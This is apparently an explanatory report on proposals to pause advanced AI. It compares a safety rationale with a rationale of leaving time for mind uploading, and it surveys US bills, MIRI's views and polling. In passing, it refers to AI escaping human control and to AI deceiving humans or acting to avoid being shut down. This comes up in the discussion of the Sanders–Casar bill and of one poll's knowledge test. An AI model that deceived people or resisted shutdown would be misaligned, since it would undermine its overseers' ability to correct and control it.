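# Safety or mind uploading as the public case for an AI pause

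## What are the two reasons for pausing AI?

An AI pause is a halt, by law or treaty, on building AI systems more capable than a set limit. It can be temporary or indefinite, and it need not affect systems already in use. Campaigners have pressed for a pause since 2023, nearly always because they think advanced AI could cause grave harm or escape human control (the safety rationale). A few thinkers also want a pause to leave time for mind uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Under this upload rationale, a pause would let people, rather than machines, become the first very capable digital minds.

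Both reasons concern superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Definitions vary in how capable the AI must be. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, refers to AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, uses the word for systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The difference matters in a law against superintelligence, because the definition determines which machines the law forbids.

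### What "pause" has meant in practice

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published on 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff explained that the pause would cover only the largest training runs, not other research or products already on the market. They also admitted that the governance reforms they wanted would take longer than six months. The laboratories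 did not stop, and they have long since built more powerful systems than GPT-4.

In October 2025 the same institute stopped asking for a pause of fixed length. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition until most scientists agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. But according to Hardin, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, told the institute that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

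The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

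Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes other terms of the bill. Firms would have to submit plans before development and win approval before public release. The bill would also forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed possible medical breakthroughs. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

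Politicians also use "pause" to mean a halt on building data centres, which house AI computers. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would do this. A company could keep training stronger models in the data centres it already has, so the halt would limit capability only indirectly. People can also want a halt for local reasons. In Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Representative Ro Khanna backs a construction pause in three states because companies forced data centres on communities there.

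When Axios asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders's call to halt AI itself, Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He was thinking of energy supply, but anyone who proposes a pause has to answer the same question, and the two reasons for pausing, safety and mind uploading, lead to different answers.

### Mind uploading and transhumanism

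Mind uploading would use a technique called whole brain emulation to produce a digital person, known as an upload. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a 2008 roadmap in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the task into imaging a brain at high enough resolution, turning the images into a working model, and finding enough computing power to run it. Sandberg and Bostrom put the chance of success by 2064 at about 50 percent. Much depends on which features of neurons a copy has to reproduce, and nobody knows that yet.

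More recent expert opinion is more skeptical. Respondents to the survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon, and one of them pointed to the Human Brain Project of 2013–2023, parts of which fell well short of their goals. According to the survey's summary, emulations will arrive, if ever, in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board), or both. The upload rationale depends on this timing, because a pause would not be needed to make room for uploads if they were likely to arrive before superintelligence anyway.

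People also disagree about whether an upload would be the same person whose brain was scanned. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) put a version of this question to people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival. It notes that even some proponents of emulation think each copy immediately becomes a distinct person. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects uploading as incoherent, arguing that a computer without a living metabolism has no consciousness. Readers who accept that argument will see no benefit in a pause to make time for uploads, however worried they are about AI.

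Uploading is a goal of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome present human limits, such as ageing and fixed intelligence. It appeals to transhumanists because a mind running on a computer might last indefinitely. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), a psychology paper, describes this as an implicit promise of immortality through technology. But a transhumanist need not support a pause, and could instead want superintelligence sooner in the hope that it would cure ageing.

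### The two rationales and the three roles of uploading

The safety argument for a pause is that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what people want, and that a failure could kill everyone or leave humans without control over their future. On this view, governments should stop the development of superintelligence until researchers can show that it can be controlled.

The upload rationale is that if machines reach superhuman ability while people are still confined to biological brains, people may never catch up. A pause would delay such machines until uploads exist.

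The two reasons can overlap. Someone may want uploads because they think a copy of a human brain would start out with human values and so be safer than a machine. Someone else may value uploading in itself, as a longer or larger life, and could favour an AI pause for that reason while thinking the danger from AI fairly small.

Uploading can play different roles in a case for a pause. It can be the reason for the pause, as in the upload rationale. It can be the planned next step, as when a campaigner argues for the pause on safety grounds and names uploading when asked what should follow. Or it can be a private hope that some supporters leave out of the public argument.

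A thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) helps distinguish the two reasons. In it, governments ban the development of anything more advanced than GPT-7, the leading system in 2030. During the pause, a company called OpenMind pursues brain emulation. It has already emulated the nervous systems of flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and it is preparing to try a human brain. A few employees hope this will lead to a digital afterlife, but that hope is remote because uploading particular people would take a large leap beyond the emulations within reach. The governments that imposed the ban need not share the hope or even know about it.

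The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows why the roles also need separate treatment outside fiction. Four of its staff members (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue for a halt because AI could escape control and wipe out humanity. The main text does not mention uploading, on which MIRI has made a separate statement. An organisation's argument for a halt can be judged separately from what it hopes will follow.

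### Where the policies part

The two rationales could support the same law for a while, but they disagree about when the pause should end. An upload pause ends when uploading works, and a safety pause ends when researchers can show that advanced systems are controllable. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending a safety pause: a research field with a years-long record of solving control problems, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

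If researchers solved the control problem five years into a pause, with uploading still decades away, supporters of a safety pause would be ready to lift it, but supporters of an upload pause would want it to continue. If uploading came first, their positions would reverse, unless the upload supporters also cared about safety. Either pause could last decades, far longer than the six months proposed in 2023. Sandberg and Bostrom give uploading even odds of arriving by 2064, 38 years from now, and Scher and colleagues allow for a safety pause lasting decades.

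The other difference is what has to happen during the pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted public money for technical AI safety research. An upload pause would also need money for brain scanning and emulation, and permission to do the work, eventually on human brains. That may be hard to ask for. In a footnote to the letter, the Future of Life Institute listed human cloning and changes to the human germline among the technologies that society had rightly held back. Uploading is arguably closer to those than to anything the institute wanted to speed up.

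A strict safety pause might block uploading by accident. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a high-end AI chip, outside monitored facilities. An emulation laboratory would presumably need far more computing power than that, so inspectors would have to decide whether its work was acceptable. Their draft also restricts research and would let the restrictions spread to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Forecasters do list brain emulation as an alternative route to general AI. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* also thought that AI could speed up the arrival of emulations, so a pause meant to make time for uploading might delay it unless the pause left narrow scientific AI alone, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

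Small changes in wording could affect whether a ban covers mind uploads. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A faithful upload would match human performance by definition, so that wording would ban it permanently if a court counted it as an AI system. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance. It would probably allow an ordinary upload but might ban one that ran faster or thought better than its original, which is the kind many transhumanists would want.

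### Framing, and support for a policy

Framing means presenting the same proposal with different reasons or a different emphasis, which can change how people judge it. Politicians often frame a proposal in several ways at once. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Sanders warns of machines slipping out of control and of "Big Tech oligarchs" deciding humanity's future, while Casar complains that AI is less regulated than the average food truck. A voter could be unmoved by the first argument but agree with the other two, even though all three support the same bill.

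People can support a policy without accepting every reason given for it. In a poll reported by Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar proposal, but backing it did not mean endorsing uploading or any other use of the time. It would be just as wrong to assume that everyone who dislikes uploading would turn against a pause if they heard uploading mentioned.

For example, early signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause had different reasons for signing. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of them, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every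 line" and signed anyway. Others wanted regulators or the public to pay attention, or thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious.

These experts tolerated reasons they did not share. But Struckman and Kupiec spoke only to people who had signed the letter, so their sample leaves out anyone who read it and did not sign because they disliked its reasons. It therefore cannot show that the public would tolerate the upload rationale in the same way.

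## Who wants a pause so that human minds can be uploaded first, and what is the argument?

Few people have publicly argued for pausing AI to allow time for mind uploading. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the others write on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites whose users have long worried about AI.

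Most people who want a pause so that human minds can be uploaded first want uploads at least partly for safety. They hope that uploaded people, probably with enhanced minds, could work out how to build a superintelligence that does no harm. They see uploading as the next step after a safety pause, and hardly anyone argues for it as the sole reason to pause.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

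In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from reckless users. The announcement mentions uploading only in two footnotes. According to one, Yudkowsky and Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, think humanity should not attempt alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) at its present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The footnote adds that staff differ in how hopeful they are about alignment research, so this was not an agreed position.

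The other footnote gives a more bureaucratic reason from Soares. Regulators may find it hard to tell when AI development can safely resume. If researchers worked on brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead, the risks would be far lower and success would be easier to recognise. The footnote also says that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy". MIRI therefore saw uploading as a possible stage on the way to superintelligence rather than a substitute for it.

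A prediction market that Yudkowsky set up on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, contains a fuller statement of the plan. People bet play money on what the reason for a good outcome would be, and one possible answer is that countries together hold off powerful AI until they have "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway into transcending humanity's window of fragility". This was the leading answer when Will Aldred quoted it in a comment under MIRI's announcement, but by February 2026 its price had fallen to 3%. Traders may have given up on worldwide coordination without coming to dislike uploading. The prices are a poor guide anyway, because traders cannot collect their winnings if everyone dies.

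The 2025 book concentrates on the ban, which a LessWrong *Book Review* describes as a global halt to frontier AI development, with monitoring of data centres and military enforcement if necessary. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, covers what should follow in more detail. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend making humans smarter through biotechnology, which they call the most promising of several options, though they are unsure it would work. They do not mention uploading there. A companion page for scientists and funders, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, lists reading on embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces.

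The website still carried this advice in June 2026, so the general plan to halt AI and then make humans smarter seems unchanged. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares still see uploading as the way to make humans smarter. They may have changed their minds about which technology will be ready first, or they may think biotechnology is easier to explain to the public.

### The argument

Put together, the various statements amount to an argument with five premises:

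1. Nobody can soon make a superintelligence safe with present methods.
2. A pause will not last for ever.
3. Uploads would think and act much like humans.
4. Uploading can arrive before the pause fails.
5. Uploads could then do the safety work.

Someone who values uploading for its own sake needs only the second and fourth, plus the belief that people would lose out if machines became superhuman first.

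### Is alignment out of reach?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. They argue on If Anyone Builds It that handing alignment to an AI would not help, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and people could not check its answer.

A commenter on MIRI's announcement thought this was too pessimistic. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. The commenter added that science sometimes advances suddenly, as physics did with special relativity, and thought researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that science can surprise people but point out that it usually advances through failed attempts, and a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody to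 try again. If researchers can solve alignment as the commenter hopes, safety does not depend on uploads.

*Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, takes an intermediate view. It argues that alignment research quickly runs into diminishing returns when researchers have no advanced AI to study. Its author would therefore pause later, once AI makes AI researchers about ten times as productive, which they expected between 2028 and 2032. The author thinks stopping earlier to concentrate on uploading would be better still but is not feasible in the current world, and advises against it. This is about as close as anyone comes to the pure upload rationale.

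### How long would a pause last?

Supporters of enhancement assume that a pause can't last indefinitely. If it could, uploading would be neither urgent nor necessary. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, describes Yudkowsky's hopes for enhanced humans as depending on an unstable delay. *New cause area*, a forum post that makes a pause the top priority, adds that "in the long run, you still need an out".

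Some people in the thread under MIRI's announcement rejected this. One wanted a pause to last until the whole world agreed to proceed and accepted the remaining risk. Another thought the right time for superintelligence was probably between a century away and never, and that people should accept being mortal animals instead of looking to uploading for salvation. The usual reply is that someone will eventually cheat or a government will change its mind. *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* also argues that a pause would probably stop work on software while chips and robots kept improving, so AI could advance very abruptly once the pause ended.

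The second and fourth premises are in tension. The pause has to be weak enough that people need a way out of it, yet strong enough to last the decades that uploading may take. Aldred noticed a version of this problem. He argued for training uploading researchers now, so that they would be ready to make the most of a pause, but conceded that the argument fails if the pause is indefinite, because they could then build the field without rushing.

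### Would uploads be like people?

An upload is attractive because it starts from a mind people already understand fairly well. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, discusses a plan by David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. The participants distinguished human-like copies from "humanish" ones, which would behave like people but work differently inside. They expected that copying the brain's physical structure would favour human-like copies. They worried that an AI trained only to predict brain activity might imitate a person well in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in others.

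Dalrymple has said that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, because nobody knows how to reproduce the way synapses change with experience. He says Yudkowsky thinks this would make them useless for reducing the danger from AI. Another commenter guessed that a mathematics olympiad medallist, uploaded on the way into the exam, would still do well. The reply was that the medallist's skill came from months of study beforehand, and that an upload unable to study could not do new research.

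Even perfect copies would have human faults. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that humans are the worst case for alignment because they want power and status, can plot and conceal, and tend to be corrupted by power. Developers also can't pause a person, copy them, restore an earlier version or read some of their thoughts, as they can with an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that the smartest humans share the basic social motives of everyone else. They think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, but that the risk is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic and become smarter only slowly, inside a well-designed institution.

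Millidge's argument was aimed at genetically enhanced humans and has less force against uploads, because an upload is a program that its operators could pause, copy or restore much as they can an AI. But that control also makes uploading frightening to others. A commenter on *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* feared that anyone with a hidden computer could own and torture slaves, and concluded that a world with uploads would need very strong oversight, perhaps by a friendly AI. If uploading did require a friendly AI first, pausing AI to upload people would defeat its own purpose.

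### Would uploading come in time?

At the end of 2025 brain emulation was still far from producing a human upload. Millidge wrote that November that saving and loading the detailed state of a brain was extremely far from current technology. According to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, researchers had by 2023 worked for more than ten years on emulating *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, without finishing, though few people worked on it and funding was low. In the second half of 2026, advocates of brain preservation still hoped to see a fly uploaded, and then a mouse. A company called Eon employs specialists in microscopy, neuroscience and emulation, and advertises its work with the slogan *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. Because the slogan describes a world that has superintelligence, it isn't a call for a pause.

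Dalrymple's plan was for human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He would slice up a preserved brain, expand the tissue to 11 times its size in each direction so that fine detail becomes visible, and photograph it with light-sheet microscopes. Expansion would increase the volume of a human brain and spinal cord from about 1,400 cubic centimetres to roughly 1.9 cubic metres. Photographing all of it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes working at current speeds. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion, before research and running costs. If a cell's shape reveals which proteins are in its membrane, X-ray scanning might be enough, with about $3 billion of equipment. Nobody knows whether it does, and one participant put the chance that these proteins would be an obstacle at about 70%.

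Uploading also requires enough computing power to run the scanned brain. A sceptical commenter estimated that running one upload at a useful speed would take about 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4. This estimate multiplies several guesses, so it could be far too high or too low, but the dialogue's participants had given no estimate of their own. The commenter also doubted that sane people would volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain. Others thought some would, including people already dying of cancer.

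All this has to happen before someone builds superintelligence. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away, or about 2032. If that forecast is right, even Dalrymple's schedule would require a pause of around eight years. But the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* did not expect emulations soon, and one commenter on MIRI's announcement thought uploading was many decades away.

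Supporters of the plan can accept all of this, since it is why they want a pause. Aldred suggested letting AI advance far enough to help with uploading research and then stopping, though he recognized that stopping too late would be dangerous. *New cause area* defends slow enhancement projects on different grounds, arguing that even if superintelligence is likely within 15 years, having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk of human extinction by perhaps a percentage point. One reader found this only partly convincing, because enhancement doesn't help if AI arrives first. The estimate concerns genetic enhancement, whose beneficiaries must grow up before they can help. Uploading adult scientists would avoid that delay, but the technology looks further off.

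Millidge objects that anyone who understood the brain's algorithms well enough could program them directly and get artificial general intelligence without uploading anybody. A pause that funded brain research might therefore produce the very technology it was meant to prevent. Scanning a brain without understanding it would avoid this problem, if it worked, and Dalrymple's plan leans toward that approach. But researchers would still need some understanding to know which details of the brain they could leave out.

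### Could uploads do the safety work?

Dalrymple's plan appealed to the dialogue's organiser because it would run alignment researchers faster without having to make them smarter. One commenter doubted that speed would be enough, and guessed that a community of unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible-sounding but wrong solution that would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also want better minds, and hope for people a step or two beyond Einstein who could notice their own errors before acting on them.

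However, enhancement is a problem for the third premise. The reason to trust an upload is that it is a copy of a person, and that reason weakens as its operators alter the upload to make it capable of the work.

Two participants in the thread under MIRI's announcement disagreed about how strongly to prefer a moratorium to uploads. The first ranked a moratorium above uploads, and uploads above superintelligence made by machine learning, and wanted uploading research to continue alongside the campaign for a moratorium. The second agreed with the order but put the moratorium far ahead, arguing that even the kindest human, turned into a superintelligence and left to run for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident, for example with a physics experiment. The second participant thought uploads would still cause a catastrophe and might gain only a few years.

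Someone in the thread replied that minds with vastly better judgement should also be vastly better at avoiding such accidents. People could upload many individuals with different values and enhance them all gradually, so that none gained power over the rest. The second participant answered that the uploads would be smarter than anyone trying to control them, especially if they got enough computing power to speed themselves up.

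Gradual enhancement seems the more promising of the two replies because it does not assume that intelligence brings caution. But somebody would have to control which uploads run, and how fast, for as long as uploads exist. That would take much the same monitoring of computers as a pause on AI, so uploading would not allow the monitoring to end early.

### Where the argument appears

Most of this discussion was among people who already accepted that AI might kill everyone. MIRI wrote its 2024 announcement for readers familiar with the subject, and Dalrymple first presented his plan at a workshop on brain emulation. One reader of the announcement asked how an organisation that needed to convince a much broader audience could publish its main views on LessWrong. Another answered that posts there reach decision-makers surprisingly often.

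MIRI has told wider audiences less about what should follow a halt. Its 2024 newsletter summarised the same strategy, without the footnotes, as seeking a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward". On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers who dislike human enhancement that they can still work together to shut down frontier AI and argue about enhancement later.

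Some people outside these circles have connected a pause with mind uploading anyway. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of leaving their transhumanist hopes, including mind uploading, out of their book while stating them elsewhere. The critic calls those hopes anti-human but also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

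## How many people support a pause for safety, and how firm is that support?

In three polls with different sponsors since August 2025, between 64% and 68% of Americans supported a pause on advanced AI. But when another poll offered voters mandatory safety standards as an alternative, only 21% chose to halt more powerful AI. The pauses in these polls were to last until AI was safe or better regulated, and none involved uploading, so the polls measure support for a pause without the upload rationale.

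### Polls on a pause and on the pace of AI

*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, by the survey company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,509 adults from the summer of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a poll of 2,000 adults from that autumn. Bryson Gillette, the communications firm that did the interviews, gives more detail in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, and Common Dreams reported the results.

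Other pollsters have asked only whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports figures for February. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result | Reason offered |
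|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, which paid for the poll itself | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Support or oppose "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure | Regulation is too weak (implied) |
| Future of Life Institute, interviews by Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for | Safety, after a list of benefits and risks |
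| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar plan to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against | Rules should come first (from the terms of the bill) |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | None |
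| AP-NORC, in Fortune | October 2026; adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly | None |

Support for a pause was almost the same in the Verasight and Data for Progress polls, a year apart, but opposition was higher in the Data for Progress poll. Verasight found about four supporters for every opponent, and Data for Progress found fewer than three. About 7% of the likely voters polled by Data for Progress had no opinion, compared with 17% of the adults polled by Verasight. Likely voters probably follow politics more closely than other adults, and they were judging a bill from two left-wing politicians, so the difference doesn't show that anyone turned against a pause during the year. Common Dreams reports that the bill had the support of 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans.

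Data for Progress asked voters for a single answer on the bill's pause and ban together, so the 68% figure does not measure support for either one alone.

Verasight found that 36% of respondents strongly favoured the pause and 31% somewhat favoured it, while only 5% strongly opposed it. Most respondents with strong views therefore supported a pause, but nearly half of its supporters favoured it only somewhat.

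### Wanting AI to go slower

About as many people say AI is moving too fast as say they support a pause, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be content with safety tests before each new product, without a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

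People also have different reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. According to Fortune, about 8 in 10 adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but said of AI's future, "I don't know where it's going to land." A pollster would record the same answer, "too fast", for Theusch, who fears for his job, and for someone who fears human extinction.

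Polls show little sign that alarming news has raised the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. The share was 63% in a Pew Research Center poll in February and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in October, even though leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown in between. The comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was. Leaving out the unsure, 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so by that measure the share would have fallen by October. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share at 71%, according to YouGov (2026), and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* puts it at 6 in 10 registered voters. These majorities are all large, and they differ by about as much as one would expect from different pollsters and wordings.

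Republican opinion may be less settled. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, Fortune reports, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump had come out against slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. Or the two pollsters may have reached different Republicans. That would fit with the 63% of Republican voters who backed the Sanders–Casar bill in September.

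Two polls also conflict on age, so it would be unwise to build a campaign on either result. The AP-NORC poll found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60, whereas the Fox News poll found voters over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast.

### What the questions told people

Verasight began its question by saying that some experts had proposed a pause. It did not say that other experts oppose one, what the downsides of a pause might be, or that AI was dangerous. The proposed pause would last until there were stronger regulations, so a person could support it because they distrusted technology companies, without believing that AI might escape human control.

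Respondents to the Future of Life Institute poll had much more to read before they gave their views on a pause. They read a description of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and then one of "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Both descriptions said that supporters expected benefits and critics warned of risks. Respondents then rated reasons for building such systems, such as curing diseases, and reasons against, such as human extinction.

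This long introduction helped by telling people what kind of AI the pollster meant and showing them arguments on both sides. But they had also just read about extinction, which most people don't think about before answering a poll. Nobody can tell from the results whether the introduction raised or lowered support for a pause.

The ratings do not single out safety as the main reason for caution, either. According to Bryson Gillette, 66% of adults thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control, and 65% said it of power being concentrated in whoever creates the technology. All six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%. People may have applied a general unease about superhuman AI to each risk.

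Some respondents may also have misread the scale. About 23% rated human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI, which seems far more people than would really think that. Some of them probably meant that extinction would be bad. If so, the poll understates how many people see these risks as reasons to hold back.

The survey produced two separate results of 64%. One is the share of adults who supported an immediate pause. The other is the share who thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. The second figure includes the 30% of all adults who chose "never".

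Pollsters have worried about leading questions since the first polls on a pause. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter for a six-month pause, the research organisation Rethink Priorities repeated another pollster's question in more neutral words. It found 51% in favour and 25% against, compared with around 60% in favour in the original polls. AI was far weaker then and fewer people had used it, so the 51% is a poor guide to opinion in 2026. But the gap between the polls still suggests that a slightly leading question can add several points to support for a pause.

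Support for regulation holds up fairly well when people hear the other side. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, against 25% who wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025. Many were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. A pause would probably lose more support to the same argument, because it would hold back more innovation than a testing rule.

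Competition with China may be a harder objection for supporters of a pause to answer, and it is the reason Trump gives for opposing a slowdown. Verasight did not mention it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) comes closest to testing it. It asked likely voters whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for AI, and the question included several objections, one of which was that China would carry on without restrictions. 55% were in favor and 26% were opposed. An international pause would demand more of the United States than shared standards, so it would presumably get less support if people heard the same objections. However, slightly fewer than half of adults in the October AP-NORC poll considered competing with China highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control.

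### Do campaigning sponsors get different results?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence and, in its summary, calls the poll "a clear mandate" for policymakers. The AI Policy Institute describes its polling as independent, but it also has a policy goal. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a representative of the AI Policy Network refers to the results as "our polling" and calls for AI legislation now. Data for Progress works mostly on progressive causes. Verasight, Pew, AP-NORC and CBS News do not campaign on AI.

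So far, the campaigners have not reported higher support for a pause than the others. The Future of Life Institute's 64% is three points below Verasight's 67%, a difference small enough to be chance, and Data for Progress was one point above Verasight. The results on regulation are also close. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a university research centre, found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, the same share preferred mandatory safety review to voluntary review.

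This comparison is reassuring about the numbers but shows little about how sponsors choose and present them. The Future of Life Institute stresses that only 5% of adults want either expert-level or superhuman AI built as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette describes 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI. Both shares are small, but the second is about three times the first because it includes people who would let companies build superhuman AI through their normal business processes.

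The Future of Life Institute also reports that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among high scorers on its knowledge test, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe or never built, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test counted "yes" as the correct answer to whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already had those worries would score higher. Knowledge may well make people more cautious, but part of this result comes from how the institute measured knowledge.

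### When people have to choose

In a yes-or-no poll, people can approve of competing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. Some of them may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, but the figures don't show which they would choose if they could have only one.

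A forced choice makes people pick between two stated options. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June 2026 that paired three policies:

- **No regulation.** Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and AI developers would face no additional rules.
- **Mandatory standards.** Developers would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI evading human control.
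- **A ban.** It would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until further research proved that such systems would be safe.

The last option is a pause in all but name, since it is temporary and has a capability limit.

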